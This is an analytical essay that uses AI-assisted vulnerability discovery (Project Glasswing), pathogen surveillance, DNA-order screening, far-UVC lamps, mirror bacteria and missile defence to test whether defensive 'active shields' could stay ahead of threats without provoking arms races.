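Computer networks and human bodies already face threats that adapt, and we have some record of how well defenders protect them. This record partly tests the claim that defenders with better AI and a head start can stay ahead. Cybersecurity is the better test of AI's role because attackers and defenders both use AI heavily, but pathogens are more like Drexler's replicators because they copy themselves.

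### A head start for software defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The company believed that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that maintain much of the world's software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. According to Anthropic (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The aim was for the partners to repair as many flaws as they could before attackers had an equally capable model.

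This resembles Drexler's leading force on a small scale, except that Anthropic could only share its advantage with defenders and could not stop rivals from catching up.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions earlier.

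It is less clear how much of this came from better AI. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, or working out how to use it to make a program misbehave. Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which tested exploitation, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months.

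Epoch AI could not separate Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws from the money spent on searching. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages in this work are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter.

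If most of the gain comes from spending, that is fairly good news for defenders. Governments and large companies can outspend a small group of attackers for decades, far longer than a seven-month lead in AI would last.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

A software flaw remains dangerous until the affected computers are running a fix. After someone finds the flaw, someone else has to confirm it and report it privately to the program's maintainers, who have to write, test and release the fix. Every user then has to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than the other steps.

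Anthropic (2026) publishes a count for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms checked | 6,376 |
| Candidates that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws that Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws for which maintainers released a fix | 629 |

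The stages overlap because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without the outside check. Maintainers had released fixes for about 12 per cent of the reported flaws, and nobody knows how many users had installed them.

Critics think the project's record is even worse. In June, Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, 2026). In November, VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted only 217 fixes and called this "a staggering failure" (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). VulnCheck's count covers the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026), while the 629 include every reported flaw that maintainers have since repaired. The higher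 figure is probably the better measure of repairs, but it still leaves a very large backlog.

The 94 per cent confirmation rate covers only the sixth of the candidates that the firms checked, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. VulnCheck says curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 later reports from Anthropic's scanner and rated six as minor. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as serious, while maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent as serious. A shield that exaggerated threats this much would soon overwhelm its inspectors.

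Human checking is the main limit. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by October. Some maintainers had already asked the company in the spring to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write fixes.

Organisations repair their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product fixed over 2,100 flaws using a weaker public model, without having to convince volunteers that the flaws were real. Careful checking also helps. KIberblick runs its own small search and checks each finding before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80 per cent of its 120 reports.

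Users then have to install the fix. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that, in Verizon's annual survey of 13,000 organisations, the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. The organisations had fully patched only 26 per cent of the flaws that the US government lists as already exploited, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. These figures predate the surge in AI-assisted discovery, so AI can't be why patching was slow.

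From January 2027, Anthropic will give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 to fix a serious flaw before it publishes the flaw, because other models increasingly find the same ones (Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026)). Secrecy protects users less when attackers are more likely to find a flaw themselves. Suppose an attacker has a 2 per cent chance each month of finding a given flaw independently. The risk over three months of secrecy is then about 6 per cent. If the monthly chance is 30 per cent, the risk over the same period is about 66 per cent.

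The shorter schedule also gives organisations less time to patch, because Anthropic will publish full technical details 30 days after a fix appears instead of 45. If Verizon's median still holds, a typical organisation that used to finish patching just before the details appeared will now finish about two weeks after. Operators of critical infrastructure often can't meet such deadlines, and Anthropic will agree separate ones with the suppliers of that infrastructure.

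### The attacks of autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining cheap open models with automated hacking tools originally built for testing defences. One such tool was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

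None of the weaknesses these attackers used were new. Their tools search faster and more thoroughly than people do and cost little to run, so they find forgotten keys and unprotected connections that nobody had noticed for years. The NCSC thinks standard good practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. The tools are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, at least until someone designs stealthier ones.

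Project Glasswing looks for unknown flaws in important software, so it couldn't stop attacks of this kind. These attackers used known weaknesses that organisations had left open, and they didn't need a model as good as Mythos Preview to do so. The rise began about five months after Glasswing did.

Data from the first half of 2026 look better for defenders. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within a month of publication, about as many as in 2024 and 2025, even though the number of published flaws had grown sharply (VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026)). Of 1,061 flaws that people found with AI tools, only 14 had evidence of exploitation (VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026)). Patrick Garrity, who tracks exploitation for VulnCheck, concluded that, so far, AI was more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first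 (Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*).

That conclusion seems reasonable for known flaws, but we can infer little from it about secret ones. A flaw enters the AI-discovered count when somebody publishes it and credits an AI tool, which attackers have no reason to do. The data also end in June, before the rise that the NCSC reported. Of the 884 flaws that VulnCheck first saw exploited in 2025, attackers had used 29 per cent on or before the day of publication (*State of Exploitation 2026*, 2026). For most of those, even installing every fix immediately would have been too late, so an organisation would have had to detect the intrusion and respond.

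That is where AI defence is least mature. David Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on autonomous defensive systems. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* states that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. One likely reason is that an attacker loses nothing if its agent breaks a hundred machines by mistake, whereas a defender's agent that wrongly disconnects a hospital's records may kill somebody. This is the autoimmune problem again, on a scale that engineers can study.

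More encouragingly, owners and maintainers can fix many flaws when they have the capacity. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in early November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month and that AI was helping people find and fix flaws "faster than ever" (Martin (2026), *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Anthropic has also begun to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and deploying the fixes (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*).

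### Finding an outbreak in sewage

An unnoticed infection is the biological equivalent of Freitas's first gram of replicators. HIV spread for decades before doctors recognised AIDS in 1981. Hospitals tend to detect a new disease only after enough people are ill in an unusual way. Researchers therefore also test sewage for pathogens, because it contains genetic material from nearly everyone in a city, including people without symptoms.

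Most sewage-monitoring programmes test for particular known pathogens, but sequencing can read whatever genetic material is in the sample. In 2025 researchers in Houston reported in the *American Journal of Public Health* that they had found measles virus by sequencing sewage collected on 7 January, ten days before the city reported its first two cases. However, their method was designed to pick out known viruses, and a new one would be harder to recognise.

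Sequencing all the genetic material in wastewater is expensive because nearly all of it comes from sources other than the virus being sought. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, found that the share that comes from the virus also varies enormously between viruses. Suppose that one fragment in ten million comes from a new virus once 1 per cent of a city has caught it, and that analysts need 100 such fragments to be confident. They must then read a billion fragments to detect the virus at that point, or ten billion to detect it at 0.1 per cent. If infections double every three days, that tenfold expense lets them detect the virus about ten days earlier.

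Delays in handling samples can easily use up those ten days. If a sample takes a week to reach the laboratory and be analysed, an outbreak that doubles every three days grows fivefold in the meantime. Faster couriers and more frequent sampling might help as much as better sequencing.

Monitoring sewage costs very little compared with monitoring people. The American national programme spent about $125 million a year and covered over a third of the population, which is roughly a dollar per person. Bostrom's freedom tags would cost over a hundred times as much per person, even on his hypothetical figure. Sewage also reveals much less about any individual. However, the programme mostly looks for pathogens already on a list, and in 2025 the US administration proposed cutting its funding to about $25 million.

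### Screening DNA orders

Suppliers of made-to-order DNA can stop some attacks before there is anything to detect. They compare each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and check who is buying. Members of the main industry group promise to do both, and estimate that they have about 80 per cent of the world's capacity to make such DNA.

That figure is a poor measure of protection, because an attacker can choose the supplier. In 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disclosed that 36 of the 38 suppliers they tested had filled disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. The pieces were harmless by themselves. That year the US government told federally funded laboratories to buy only from suppliers that screen. A May 2025 executive order called for a revised policy within 90 days, but officials missed the deadline.

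AI can weaken the screening software too. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, without making any of them. Some screening programs missed many of the variants, so the team told the developers privately and helped them write an update. The updated programs caught on average 97 per cent of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

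This went much as Glasswing was supposed to. It worked partly because only a few developers had to write the update and a limited number of suppliers had to install it. The 3 per cent that the filter misses is more worrying than it sounds if attackers can keep trying, though each rejected order also reveals them to the supplier. A 97 per cent filter would protect suppliers better if they shared their rejections, so that a refused customer could not try another firm unnoticed.

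### Cleaning the air

Unlike the defences described so far, far-ultraviolet light does not depend on recognising the threat, because it damages viruses and bacteria of all kinds. Its wavelength, about 222 nanometres, is too short to penetrate far into living skin or eyes, so people can stay in the room while the lamps are on. A building with such lamps does not need to classify a pathogen or decide how to respond, so there is no risk of a false alarm.

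Far-UVC light has performed very well in laboratory tests. Eadie and colleagues (2022) used it to reduce airborne bacteria by 98 per cent in a room-sized chamber. *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus in an occupied room* (Buonanno and colleagues, 2024) reports a 99.8 per cent reduction in airborne virus in a room where people were working.

Reducing the microbes in one room may reduce infections by a smaller proportion. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) tested an older type of germicidal ultraviolet light in Australian care homes, and their main analysis found only about 9 per cent fewer respiratory infections, a difference that could have been due to chance. Residents could still infect one another in places without lamps. Suppose that each infected person would infect three others if there were no lamps, that half of those infections would happen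 in rooms where lamps are then installed, and that the lamps prevent 98 per cent of the infections in those rooms. Each case would still lead to about 1.5 others, so the outbreak would keep growing. To stop it, the lamps would have to cover the rooms where about 68 per cent of infections would otherwise happen.

Lamps cost from several hundred to a few thousand dollars in 2025, so equipping most shared indoor spaces would be a very large project. They also produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs, so rooms with lamps need ventilation. But owners could install them years before an attack without knowing what the attack would be, an advantage few other defences against pathogens have.

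### Vaccines in a hundred days

Vaccines show the same delay as software fixes. In January 2020, Moderna finalised the design of its coronavirus vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The first volunteer received it in March, but no Western regulator authorised a coronavirus vaccine until December. AI could do little to shorten a two-day design process, and trials and manufacturing took most of the other eleven months.

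The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccines, wants to reduce the time from identifying a new virus to authorising a vaccine to 100 days. If cases doubled every three days throughout that period, one case would become more than eight billion. If defenders detected the outbreak at 1,000 cases and slowed the doubling time to ten days, there would be about a million cases 100 days later. A fast vaccine can therefore complete the response, but until it is ready, defenders need sewage monitoring to detect the outbreak, and clean air and protective equipment to slow it.

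Authorising a vaccine also doesn't ensure that people receive it. At the end of 2021, a year after the first vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. A head start can also shrink for political reasons. In August 2025 the US government ended 22 projects, together worth nearly $500 million, to develop vaccines like Moderna's.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and the scientists who assessed the danger in 2024 thought it was at least a decade away.

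*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) summarised that assessment, which came with a technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to mirror versions. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest mirror ones. The team could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

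This is a problem for Drexler's argument from living things, because they evolved their defences against replicators built from the same kinds of parts as themselves. A mirror bacterium would be an early example of a designed replicator that is new to those defences. It would still be far slower than Freitas's machines, and it would have to live on the limited range of nutrients that both ordinary and mirror life can use.

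The technical report is pessimistic about countermeasures. Doctors might be able to protect some people with existing antibiotics, and perhaps with others developed in advance. Treating enough crops would be much harder, and treating forests would be impossible. The scientists also considered releasing engineered viruses or predators to attack mirror bacteria, which is about the closest biological equivalent to Drexler's white blood cells, but they doubted that these would remove an established population.

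Sewage sequencing would probably miss mirror bacteria because the enzymes it uses work only on ordinary DNA. Ultraviolet light should work equally well on mirror and ordinary bacteria because its effect doesn't depend on identifying them, but it is useful only indoors.

The assessment therefore recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence shows that they would be safe. Later discussion has mostly been about where research should stop. In 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on mirror cells. The same year, Ting Zhu, a chemist who makes mirror molecules, argued in *Nature* that mirror organisms are far off and that fears about them should not stop useful work on the molecules, which might lead to longer-lasting drugs. The two positions are fairly compatible, since individual mirror molecules can't reproduce.

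Restraint is plausible here because very few laboratories could attempt the work, and some of their scientists warned about it. Restraint would be much harder to rely on once the methods became cheap.

### What would carry over to a general shield?

An active shield would almost certainly face the same shortage of people to act on findings. A shield with excellent sensors could produce thousands of credible warnings that nobody had time to check, as Glasswing did. In that case, spending on inspectors, repair teams and stockpiles would be more useful than spending on more sensors.

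Remote repair is only partly possible for defences against pathogens. A phone maker can send a fix to a billion devices overnight, giving them all the same protection, but nobody can send people or trees a new immune system. Living things need either a vaccine, which takes months to make and deliver, or protection installed in their surroundings beforehand, such as germicidal lamps.

Drexler's shield would share features with both cases. Its machines could receive new instructions, as phones do, so defenders might correct a blind spot everywhere within hours of discovering it. But an attacker who broke into the update channel could reprogram every machine at once. If the designers removed the channel, they would have to replace the machines in the soil each time somebody invented a new replicator.

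Cyber defenders also study thousands of successful break-ins every year and use what they learn to improve their defences, and most victims recover. People learn from epidemics in the same way, but epidemics do far more harm. Defenders against a fast replicator or a mirror bacterium would have only simulations, small contained tests and near misses to learn from, so good results against ordinary hackers would be weak evidence of how the shield would perform in its first real attack.

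## Could states deploy a shield without provoking a war?

States can install germicidal lamps or repair their software without provoking a war, but a shield that can destroy weapons could provoke one, because rival states rely on their weapons to deter attack. If the shield would make those weapons useless, a rival has a reason to strike before the shield is complete. Strategists call this first-strike instability, a situation in which each side gains by attacking first because it fears that the other will.

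### How a defence can help an attacker

A shield that can stop only a small share of an enemy's missiles is mainly useful to a state that strikes first. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and its rival builds a shield that can stop 100 of them. If the country launches all its missiles first, 900 get through, so the shield gives the rival very little protection. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 900 missiles on the ground, the shield can stop the 100 that are left.

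| The rival's shield | Missiles that get through in a first strike of 1,000 | Missiles that get through in a retaliation of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 |
| Stops up to 100 missiles | 900 | 0 |
| Stops up to 900, but ignores launches of fewer than 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

The last row is a version of Drexler's orbital missile defence that would fire only at massive flights of missiles. The threshold leaves the victim of a first strike able to retaliate, which may matter more than its protection against false alarms. However, an attacker could evade the defence by launching two waves of 500 missiles. The threshold also reassures rivals only if they are sure that the owner can't lower it.

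Real arsenals are harder to destroy than this example suggests, because many missiles are on submarines or mobile launchers. But military planners tend to prepare for bad cases, and a shield makes those cases worse.

Even a defence that can't attack anything may alarm a rival. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a 1997 conference, Mark Gubrud considered deep shelters that self-copying machines might dig for a whole population within days. He thought a nuclear power's rivals would obviously find such a project alarming, because it would make a nuclear exchange easier to survive. This is a problem for Drexler's definition of an active shield as something that protects without threatening, because shelters that are harmless by themselves make a country with missiles more dangerous.

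The Foresight Institute adds that any power able to deploy a restrained shield could also deploy an equally powerful one without the restraints. Design-ahead makes this worse, because a state that has already designed and simulated its shield could start building as soon as the tools exist. Its rivals would then have very little time to find out whether it was building the restrained version. Everyone would gain if all sides deployed together, but each side has to fear that another will deploy early. The institute writes, "We have no simple answer to this problem." It suggests defence pacts, trade and contacts between scientists to offset the danger. These probably make war less likely, but they take years to build and wouldn't help much in a crisis that lasted days.

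### Gubrud's arms race

Gubrud distinguished two kinds of instability. An arms race is unstable if a side can gain a real advantage by surging ahead, and a crisis is unstable if a side can gain one by moving first. He expected molecular manufacturing to cause both.

The first follows from exponential growth. If a side's factories double in number every D hours and it starts t hours before its rival, it will outnumber the rival by a factor of

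2^(t/D)

Gubrud suggested that mature systems might double in as little as 15 minutes. A rival that started half an hour late would then be outnumbered four to one, and he thought a ratio of a few to one might be enough for a surprise attack to succeed. A two-hour delay would make the ratio 256 to one. The growth would stop only when one side ran short of materials or energy, perhaps within a day. Drexler had similarly written in *Engines of Creation* that a one-day lag could be fatal.

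The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time. If automated factories took a year to double, a side that secretly began a month early would be only 6 per cent ahead, and monthly inspections would be enough. Gubrud expected early systems to be slower and to need special facilities, which inspectors could look for.

In his argument about crises, he expected rival machines to fill places nobody owns, such as the oceans and space, until they were close to one another everywhere. An attacker could then order all its machines to fire at the same instant. If the machines are a kilometre from their targets, a laser takes about three millionths of a second to arrive, while a warning takes a thousand times longer to reach a unit 1,000 kilometres away. Even an automatic counterattack would come too late for most of the victim's forces.

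Gubrud's argument about weapons also applies to Drexler's planetary immune system. If two states each released defensive machines into the same ocean, these small armed devices would be within range of each other. A machine able to dismantle a replicator could probably dismantle a rival's defensive machine too. Each shield would therefore be vulnerable to a surprise attack by the other, even if both states only wanted protection from replicators.

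He doubted that any country would ever gain a large enough lead to disarm its rivals safely, but he thought fear of such a lead was the most compelling reason to expect an arms race. States that fell behind might build more nuclear weapons, perhaps millions. He thought the most urgent remedy was a treaty against placing or testing destructive devices in orbit, and he wanted states to agree on inspections while they were still at peace.

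### Weapons that can only defend

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to destroy their sovereignty, even if it could do so easily. Without some reassurance, those adversaries might start a preventive war to stop the United States from becoming too strong.

Patell and Guest use a simple model to show why a promise is weak reassurance. Let V be what an aggressive government would gain by dominating its rivals, and m the penalty for breaking its promise. The government keeps the promise only if m is at least as large as V. A ruined reputation is probably too small a penalty for a state that no longer needs anyone's goodwill. Spending money in advance to show good intentions works even less well, because the money is gone whether or not the government attacks. It would still gain V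 by attacking, and would gladly pay to look peaceful until it was ready.

Active shields would avoid this difficulty by removing the option of attacking. Patell and Guest class them as speculative, and their discussion gives four conditions:

- Rivals can verify that a weapon has the restriction and that its owner can't remove it.
- Rivals can check that the owner isn't building replacements without the restriction.
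- Restricted weapons make up a large enough share of the owner's arsenal.
- Neither the owner nor a rival can deceive the weapon about whether an attack has happened.

These conditions interfere with one another. Suppose two rivals each have 1,000 unrestricted missiles and one hides another 50. Its 5 per cent advantage hardly matters. But if each replaces all but 20 of its 1,000 missiles with active shields, the 50 hidden missiles give the cheat 70 against 20. The larger the share of restricted weapons, the better inspectors have to be at finding unrestricted ones. AI that designs weapons quickly would make inspection even harder, because a state could keep the designs on a computer and build nothing until it was ready.

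Resistance to deception may be the hardest condition to meet. A weapon that fires only after an attack needs a reliable way to determine whether one has occurred, and its owner could stage one. In 1939 Germany staged a Polish raid on its own radio station at Gleiwitz as a pretext for invading Poland. A rival would instead want to hide a real attack so that the weapon stays locked. If a machine-learning system makes the determination, both could exploit it, because such systems are still easy to fool with carefully chosen inputs. Patell and Guest note that each state would also push for criteria that it privately knew how to trick.

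### Why location is easier to check

Patell and Guest think that a limit on where a weapon works would be easier to agree on and harder to cheat than a ban on first strikes. Their example is a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that disables itself if it enters an adversary's airspace. Fairly simple instruments can determine a weapon's location, whereas a weapon built to obey a ban on first strikes would have to determine who started a war. Inspectors would also have a much smaller program to examine, although they would still need some way to stop the owner from changing the map of where the weapon works.

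The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 provides some evidence for this. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build large early-warning radars only at the edges of their territory, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could help guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites found such a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from the relevant border. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. The two sides argued about its purpose for six years, but nobody could dispute where it was, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

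A location limit suits some shields much better than others. It would suit defensive machines in the soil, which could shut down outside their owner's borders and so couldn't invade a neighbour. It wouldn't suit nuclear missiles kept for retaliation, which couldn't deter Russia if they were unable to enter it. It also wouldn't suit interceptors in low orbit, which pass over much of the world every day. They are put there mainly to hit missiles soon after launch, which means firing over or near the rival's territory.

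Patell and Guest think partial reassurance can be enough. A rival may doubt that AI can give anyone overwhelming power, that the United States will get it first, or that Washington would use it to destroy other states. If the rival gives each claim a 60 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is about 22 per cent. If domination would be twice as bad for the rival as a preventive war, attacking would make sense only when that chance was above 50 per cent, so even a fairly suspicious government would wait.

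By the same arithmetic, a shield could backfire. A working shield would be good evidence that its owner had the technology to dominate. If it raised the first two figures to 90 per cent and its restrictions lowered the third to 40 per cent, the total would rise from 22 to 32 per cent. In this invented case, the rival would have more reason to attack even though it trusted the owner's intentions more. Patell and Guest see a similar risk in changing the rules for secret weapons programmes, since a new rule about AI weapons might suggest that such weapons were coming.

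### Drexler's plan to deploy together

In essays from 2024 and 2025, Drexler tries to avoid the problem by having rivals build their defences together. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* proposes that governments keep competing for now but prepare detailed plans for a late change of course. When the dangers of the race become obvious, the governments would deploy defensive systems and set up inspections in coordinated steps.

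Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* considers a rival that refuses to cooperate. He scores mutual cooperation at 95 for each side, victory at 100 and defeat at −100. If both sides seek domination, neither can know in advance whether it will get 100 or −100. He argues that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would cooperate, but that states don't consider this option because they assume a stable defence is technically impossible.

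By Drexler's own scores, however, knowing that cooperation is feasible would not be enough to make states cooperate. If its rival cooperates, a state scores 100 by seeking domination and 95 by cooperating. If its rival seeks domination, a state that does the same has an even chance of winning, worth 0 on average, while a state that cooperates scores −100. Each side therefore does better by seeking domination whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

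Inspection can remove the temptation to cheat. Suppose inspectors have a chance d of catching a cheat in time, and that both sides then return to the race. Cheating is worth 100(1 − d) on average, which is less than the 95 for cooperation if d is above 5 per cent. On these scores, even quite poor inspection would be enough. But Drexler concedes that his figures may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". If a government valued cooperation at only 50, inspectors would need a better than even chance of catching it cheating. No government would feel safe with inspectors who missed 95 per cent of cheats, since the other side might be less rational than the model assumes.

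"Coercive cooperation" means pressing a rival to accept an arrangement that benefits both sides. Drexler prefers warnings to threats, a distinction he takes from the strategist Thomas Schelling. A threat is a promise of punishment, which the rival may not believe because carrying it out may also hurt the state that made it. A warning is a description of what is likely to happen anyway, such as a race that could destroy both countries. Drexler also wants the technical case for shared defence to be public, so that officials in the rival government can check it and argue for it themselves.

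This approach makes sense when a rival has misunderstood its options, but it is less convincing when the problem is distrust. A warning about the dangers of a race sounds much like a threat when it comes from the country that is winning. Drexler expects AI analysis "of superhuman depth" to help persuade people, but a government has good reason to doubt such analysis when it comes from its opponent's computers. It could check the argument with its own AI, but a state that is losing the race may not have one that is good enough. Drexler also suggests that a state that understands the offer and still refuses it may be showing hostile intent, but it may just fear that the inspectors will use their access to choose targets for an attack.

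Timing is an even bigger difficulty. Drexler relies on uncertainty about the outcome to push both sides towards a deal, and he wants the change of course to come late but before a crisis. However, he concedes in a note that one side might become confident late in the race, and its adversary might then see a reason to strike first. The leader could stop feeling pressure to cooperate just as the other side became most frightened. Waiting also gives both sides more time to learn that a defence is possible, so the best moment would be hard to recognise even with good intelligence.

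Deploying shields in small steps would reduce the danger. If two states deploy their shields in 20 equal steps and check each other after every one, a state that cheats on one step gains only a twentieth of a shield before the other can stop. But if each check takes three months, the whole process takes five years, and Drexler thinks the change might have to happen within months. AI could speed up the analysis, though inspectors would still have to visit factories. Drexler points out that weapons makers could easily move from offensive to defensive work because the technologies have so much in common, but this overlap would also make it easy for them to move back.

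### From the ABM Treaty to the Strategic Defense Initiative

Missile defence is the only kind of shield that nuclear powers have already built, negotiated over and quarrelled about. In the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave themselves almost undefended. Each could protect two sites, reduced to one in 1974, with up to 100 interceptors at each site, and neither could develop or test interceptors based in space. They reasoned that if one side built a large defence, the other would build more missiles to get past it.

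In 1983, President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for defences that would include weapons in space. Drexler was writing about this plan when he contrasted active shields with space weapons. He proposed two ways to reassure the Soviet Union. The democracies could build a shield alone but let other nations inspect the key designs, components and production steps. He thought inspectors could learn what a system would do without learning how to make it. Alternatively, the two sides could build a shield jointly while sharing as little technology as possible.

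Reagan made a similar offer at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, when he told the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that the United States would share its missile defence. Gorbachev didn't believe him, and replied that the Americans wouldn't even share equipment for milking cows. The two men came close to agreeing on enormous cuts in nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev wanted to confine work on space defences to the laboratory and Reagan refused. The talks failed over this issue, even though nobody had built such a defence and many scientists thought it would never work.

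It didn't cause a war, and the superpowers signed a treaty on medium-range missiles the next year. Money also became a limit, and the Congressional Budget Office's *CBO Study on Alternative Missions and Budget for Strategic Defenses* (1989) considered what the programme might do instead if Congress sharply cut its funds. The slow pace probably made the programme less dangerous, since Moscow had years to see that no working shield was about to appear.

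The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build a small defence against countries such as North Korea. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer. At the time the United States had 44 long-range interceptors, far too few to stop an attack by Russia, which had well over a thousand deployed warheads. Putin may have wanted the weapons anyway, but he could cite the shield as a reason for them, and Russian officials were worried about how much larger it might become.

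### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much larger shield, now called Golden Dome, to defend against missile attacks of every kind, including attacks by Russia and China. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* put the cost of a broadly similar system at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, had given a figure of $185 billion over ten years. Spread evenly, these come to $60 billion and $18.5 billion a year, so the annual figures differ by a factor of about three, rather than the six or seven in the headlines.

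The two figures also describe different systems. The budget office had no official design to work from, so it costed "one illustrative approach", according to AP's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). Interceptors in space account for about 60 per cent of its total, or some $720 billion (Defence Industry Europe's *Congressional Budget Office estimates Golden Dome missile defense system*). Guetlein says that outside estimates simply multiply the cost of older systems (NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026)). An earlier national missile defence gives some reason to doubt low official figures. In 2000, government estimates of its cost were nearly three to five times the Pentagon's usual figure, though they too covered longer periods or a larger system (Boese's *Official Projections of NMD Costs Rise by Billions* (2000)).

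Even at $1.2 trillion, the system would probably fail to stop an all-out attack (Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026)). The Pentagon's current aims are narrower. In September 2026 Guetlein said the priority was defence against an attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise strike on the country's leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due by 2028, would connect existing defences, and a second would add newer technology by 2035. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

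The narrower aim is much more achievable, but it makes Golden Dome resemble the small shield in the table. A defence that can stop a few dozen missiles would be useful against North Korea and against any missiles an enemy had left after an American first strike. China has more reason than Russia to worry about this because its arsenal is much smaller. The first stage of Golden Dome is meant mainly for small attacks, which a shield with Drexler's threshold of a thousand missiles would ignore.

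Russia has responded much as Gubrud would have predicted. Konstantin Vorontsov, a foreign ministry official, told the United Nations in October that Golden Dome was evidence of aggressive American aims and would allow the use of force in and from space, according to the Russian state outlet Vesti.ru's *МИД* (2026). A month earlier the United States had acknowledged that it already operates weapons in orbit, though these are not part of Golden Dome itself (CNA's *Russia says there is still time to stop an arms race* (2026)). The Space Force said the weapons could defend American forces against hostile action, but China and Russia objected (Hindustan Times' *China, Russia disapprove of US' space weapons* (2026)). Both governments have reasons to criticise American weapons whatever those weapons do, but the Space Force released so few details that outsiders cannot check that the weapons are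 defensive.

A lack of money may again slow progress. In November, a Republican-led Senate committee's draft bill cut most or all of a $17 billion request for Golden Dome (Lawrence's *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (2026)). The program's deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said the same week that work was continuing with money from the 2026 budget (DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026)).

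Golden Dome so far meets none of Patell and Guest's conditions. Its managers have announced no restriction that a rival could verify, and the United States is keeping its offensive nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon has refused to brief the Congressional Budget Office on the design. Drexler's version would require the Pentagon to show the key parts to inspectors from Russia and China.

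## What if the shield comes too late or leaves gaps?

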